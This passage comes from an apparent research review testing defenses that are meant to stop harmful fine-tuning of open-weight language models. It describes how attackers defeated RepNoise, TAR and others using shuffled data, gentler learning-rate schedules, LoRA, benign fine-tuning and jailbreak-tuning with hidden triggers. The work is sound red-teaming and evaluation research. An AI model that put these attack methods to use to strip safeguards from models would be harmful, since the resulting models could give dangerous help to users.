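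The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a defense, because an attacker with the weights can do both. It matters more for explaining the results. Zloczower and colleagues attribute them to training that moves the model beyond the region or simulated attack that the defender prepared for, but they did not measure how far the weights moved or whether the defenses failed at the predicted distance.

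The timing also raises a question about their conclusion that most defenses delay harmful fine-tuning. They report that harmfulness typically rose over the same range of training in defended models as in undefended ones. That range may be wide enough to include a moderate delay, but the overlap suggests that many of the defenses did not delay the increase for long.

A defender also can't use the curves to find the smallest number of steps an attacker would need, because the learning rate took 337 steps to reach its peak. The learning rates of the first 104 steps add up to only about as much as 16 steps at the peak rate.

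In CTRAP's original tests, resistance already weakened as the attack grew. Yi and colleagues always trained for 20 passes in batches of ten, so increasing the data from 100 to 500 harmful examples also lengthened training from 200 to 1,000 steps. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate of harmful answers with CTRAP stayed below 3% up to 300 examples, then rose to 7.2% at 400 and 11.3% at 500, still far below the control's. By 500 examples, Booster and RepNoise had lost almost all their advantage, with rates within three percentage points of the undefended model's.

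The later study used 18 times as many different examples as Yi and colleagues' largest attack, but only 3.4 times as many steps. Its highest learning rate was also ten times theirs. Its attack was therefore stronger in ways other than length. But harmfulness also rose in every run at $10^{-5}$, the rate Yi and colleagues used, so the higher learning rates can't fully explain the result.

This pattern extends beyond the six defenses. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that other researchers who tested the best defenses found resistance to only several hundred steps.

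Two more attacks would help separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. One would use 100 examples for 3,375 steps, and the other would use 9,000 examples for a single pass. If SDD resisted the first attack but not the second, it would be vulnerable to varied data. If it resisted neither, researchers could track the SDD model's answers to ordinary questions during the attack to see whether harmful training ever damages its general ability, as Chen and colleagues intended.

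## What happens when the attack's settings or type change

An attacker can also defeat some defenses without training for longer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They made small changes to the original attacks, such as reordering the training examples, and both defenses often failed. Some failures exposed faults in the original tests, some were due to chance, and others showed real limits of the defenses.

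### The retests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues chose these two defenses because both papers define a threat model and what counts as failure. They attacked the original researchers' published models and stayed within the stated threat models, which cover fine-tuning but not other ways of editing weights.

The RepNoise model had refused more than 90% of harmful questions even after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks, some up to 5,000 steps long. The TAR retests measured accuracy on the biosecurity part of the WMDP exam, where guessing scores 25% and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 71%.

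| Defense | Change to the original test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Examples in random order, five runs | At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful run matched the undefended model |
| RepNoise | A standard training program | About as harmful as the undefended model |
| RepNoise | 100 harmless examples instead of harmful ones | Much of the harmfulness returned |
| TAR | Examples in random order, five runs | Over 60% accuracy in the best run of each of three attacks |
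| TAR | A gentler learning-rate schedule | Most of the lost accuracy returned every time |
| TAR | Training only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| TAR, first release | A different prompt format, no training | Over 45% accuracy |

Most of these changes require no extra computation from the attacker. The gentler schedule needed about as much computation as the original attack, and fine-tuning on the harmless examples needed less than half as much as the original attack with 10,000 harmful ones.

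### Faults in the original tests

In the original attack on RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues' code computed the loss on the question and on filler tokens as well as on the answer. Training programs add filler tokens to short examples so that every example in a batch has the same length, and they normally leave these tokens out of the loss. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used Hugging Face program and computed the loss only on the answers, RepNoise's advantage disappeared. They changed several details at once, so the filler may explain only part of the difference.

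Testing the attack on an undefended model as a control would not have exposed this fault. The flawed attack still made the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful, so it appeared to work, even though it was too weak for the defended model.

About 75% of the questions in the RepNoise test also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. Qi and colleagues built separate sets, still drawn from BeaverTails, with 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. The RepNoise model again did no better than the undefended one, so the overlap doesn't account for the change in conclusion.

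TAR's test had a different fault, which Tamirisa and colleagues traced after the retest. The software that distributes examples among processors had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they ran the same 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. In every run, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps before the runs diverged.

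The revised TAR paper claims only that the defense resists attackers with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and it averages each attack over three seeds. Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results contradict the earlier claim about thousands of steps but don't show what happens within 500. Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe, which may certify only that the safe holds for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools.

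Tamirisa and colleagues also found a mistake in how they had built the first TAR model. The ordinary text used to preserve the model's general ability contained a good deal of the biosecurity material that the model was meant to lose. Tests in the usual exam format missed this because they only compare the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the question. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a second model, which did not have this weakness when Qi and colleagues checked it.

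### Variation between runs

The original RepNoise code presented the examples in the same order every time and always chose the model's most probable next token, so repeating the test would have given the same score. Five new runs with the examples in random order produced a range of scores that included both the published score and scores as high as the undefended model's.

TAR showed the same pattern. According to the original paper, two of the three attacks recovered no biosecurity knowledge and the other brought accuracy to about 45%. Those results were also within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine outcomes. An attacker, however, can simply try again. If a defense stops 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed with probability

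$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that RepNoise was sensitive to the choice of settings. They also warned in a footnote that a thorough search for attack settings could defeat it, and that nobody should yet consider it a comprehensive defense. But their main results give one score per attack with no range, so a reader who looked only at those would be too confident in the defense.

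A later comparison shows that a single seed can change a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* first found that RepNoise did better than BECON, the defense the paper proposes, in two tests with purely harmful data, and then repeated both tests with two more seeds. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each seed.

| Attack | RepNoise | RepNoise, mean | BECON | BECON, mean |
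|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes over the data | 15.7, 44.4, 36.9 | 32.3 | 27.5, 24.6, 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ | 9.6, 46.2, 42.2 | 32.7 | 34.3, 33.1, 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed. Its mean harmfulness is still slightly lower in the second test, but the gap is much smaller than the spread between its runs. If an attacker trains three models and keeps the most harmful, BECON limits harmfulness better in both tests, to 27.5% against RepNoise's 44.4% in the first and 34.3% against 46.2% in the second.

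The comparison probably makes RepNoise look a little better than randomly chosen tests would. The BECON paper repeated only the two tests that RepNoise had won. RepNoise was probably lucky in those first runs, and the means include them. Choosing the tests this way may also exaggerate how much RepNoise's results vary, but Qi and colleagues found large variation too, using other attacks.

### Settings and data the defenses did not withstand

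TAR failed against a gentler learning-rate schedule, and neither chance nor faulty code explains the failure. Qi and colleagues found this weakness by examining the attacker's training. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the loss spiked. The researchers suspect that these oversized steps damaged the model and that this damage caused much of TAR's resistance. They therefore designed a schedule that began with smaller steps and reduced them again later. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly to nearly zero, and the model recovered most of its biosecurity knowledge with either training program.

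Tamirisa and colleagues chose TAR's entropy objective to avoid relying on an early spike like this, and it worked against the attacks they trained against. But the result with the gentler schedule suggests that the protection still depended on an unstable start, much as some image defenses had depended on a useless gradient.

LoRA also defeated TAR, as the original TAR paper had reported. Readers could easily miss this because only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA and the headline figure was an average. If those two attacks brought accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be about 28%, which would look like a successful defense even though anyone using LoRA could get past it. Twenty of the 28 attacks were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with the same biosecurity dataset, so the attacks were less varied than their number suggests.

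RepNoise had already failed against harmful examples from outside BeaverTails, and even harmless training could weaken it. In Rosati and colleagues' own tests, an attack with 1,000 harmful examples produced a harmfulness score of 0.08. The score rose to 0.27 when they trained the model on one particular harmless dataset before the same attack, though four other harmless datasets had no such effect. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested RepNoise and found that the model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after five kinds of attack. They didn't attack an undefended version of the same model, so their result doesn't show whether RepNoise made the attacks any harder.

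Broader tests of the released models also found damage, most of which a multiple-choice exam alone would have missed. The second TAR model scored 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 66% for the original, matching the loss Tamirisa and colleagues reported. But its accuracy fell from 74% to 5% on school mathematics problems and from 55% to 21% on programming problems. It often answered simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also became less safe in other respects, giving the most harmful kind of answer to 18.8% of the instructions in the 2023 benchmark, up from 4.3%.

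### TamperBench's search over attacks and settings

The retests covered two defenses and a handful of attacks. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same broad set of attacks on many models. Their main comparison covered 21 models: 16 ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For these five, they used the defense developers' published weights, so they can't have weakened a defense by rebuilding it badly.

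The nine kinds of tampering include deliberate attacks and harmless fine-tuning, which stands in for accidental damage. Three of the attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples written in the style of jailbreak prompts. An embedding attack doesn't change the weights but alters the model's internal vectors while it answers. The scores below are StrongREJECT averages over the 21 models. They use the most harmful result from each 40-trial search, counting only trials that stayed within the limit on lost ability.

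| Kind of tampering | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's goals against each other | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with an unusual writing style | 0.76 |
| Embedding attack | Not stated, but comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
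| Harmless fine-tuning, of all weights or with LoRA | Not stated, but higher than before training |

The most effective attack was only slightly better than ordinary harmful fine-tuning. For the defenses that failed here, a search over the settings of ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which their designers could have foreseen, was therefore nearly enough to defeat them.

That limit, a drop of a tenth from the model's own starting score, was measured on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues used only this test because other abilities tended to decline with it. When a model lost at least a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, it also lost at least a tenth on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. But with 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two points, and the limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points. Some models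 near the limit may have landed on the wrong side of it by chance.

A limit set relative to a model's score before the attack is also a weak test when that score is low. The published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. An attacked TAR model therefore needed only about 16% to count as having kept its ability, while guessing would score about 10%.

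TAR did best of the five published defenses against the worst attack, lowering the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. Some of that reduction may come from poorer answers instead of more refusals, because the model's ability was low. TamperBench's experiments cover only refusals, so they do not test TAR's more ambitious claim about restricting dangerous knowledge.

The ranking changed with the attack. CRL, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests, helped most clearly against accidental damage. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35, but after malicious attacks both averaged 0.85. A developer worried about customers weakening a model by mistake might reasonably choose CRL, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted a harmful model.

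Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. The defenses' rankings also differed between models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. With SDD, Booster, CRL or RSN-Tune, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the attacked models averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Such models may sound harmful without being able to give much correct help.

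Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, in case the original settings were wrong for these models. They tuned both defenses against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. This attack is closer to what Booster was designed for, where customers of a fine-tuning service may upload only a few harmful examples. With tuned settings, Booster lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

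Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses ended with a score of at least 0.82. Booster can therefore work well within a narrow threat model, at least on some models, and its failure against the stronger attack reflects a limit of the method more than a poor choice of settings. The evidence is incomplete because the search chose settings that did well against the weak attack and might have missed better ones for the strong attack. The researchers also didn't tune SDD this way.

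The defended models were all small, but size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In a shorter search on undefended models, harmful LoRA training with 64 examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers. These results don't show whether a defense would work better or worse on larger models.

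### Resisting retraining without losing harmful knowledge

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information from the model or make it unusable. To test whether the information was gone, Qi and colleagues trained the defended models on unrelated data, which should not bring back information that a model no longer contains.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of a RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Some of the examples trained the model to be completely obedient, and the others were ordinary Alpaca instructions chosen because such examples tend to weaken safety training. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand attacks of this kind. The retest used 25 passes over the data, and differences in settings like this one may explain the different outcomes. Either way, 100 harmless examples can't have taught the model to answer a wide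 range of harmful questions, so RepNoise must have left most of that ability in place.

Similarly, training a TAR model only on the text that TAR was supposed to leave alone restored most of its accuracy on the biosecurity exam. That text might have taught the model some of the relevant biology. But with some settings and seeds, training on biology text also restored accuracy on the chemical and cybersecurity exams, and biology text is very unlikely to have taught the model about cyberattacks. TAR therefore seems to have suppressed much of the knowledge these exams test instead of removing it.

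Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that models protected by TAR and SEAM could be made to comply with harmful requests without any fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge was still in the model. A defense can therefore resist harmful fine-tuning and still leave the model dangerous. This matters particularly for self-destruction defenses, because only harmful training is meant to trigger the collapse, so the model keeps all of its abilities if an attacker never trains it. Developers who want to claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge need to test for that knowledge directly, in several formats, and also test the model after fine-tuning.
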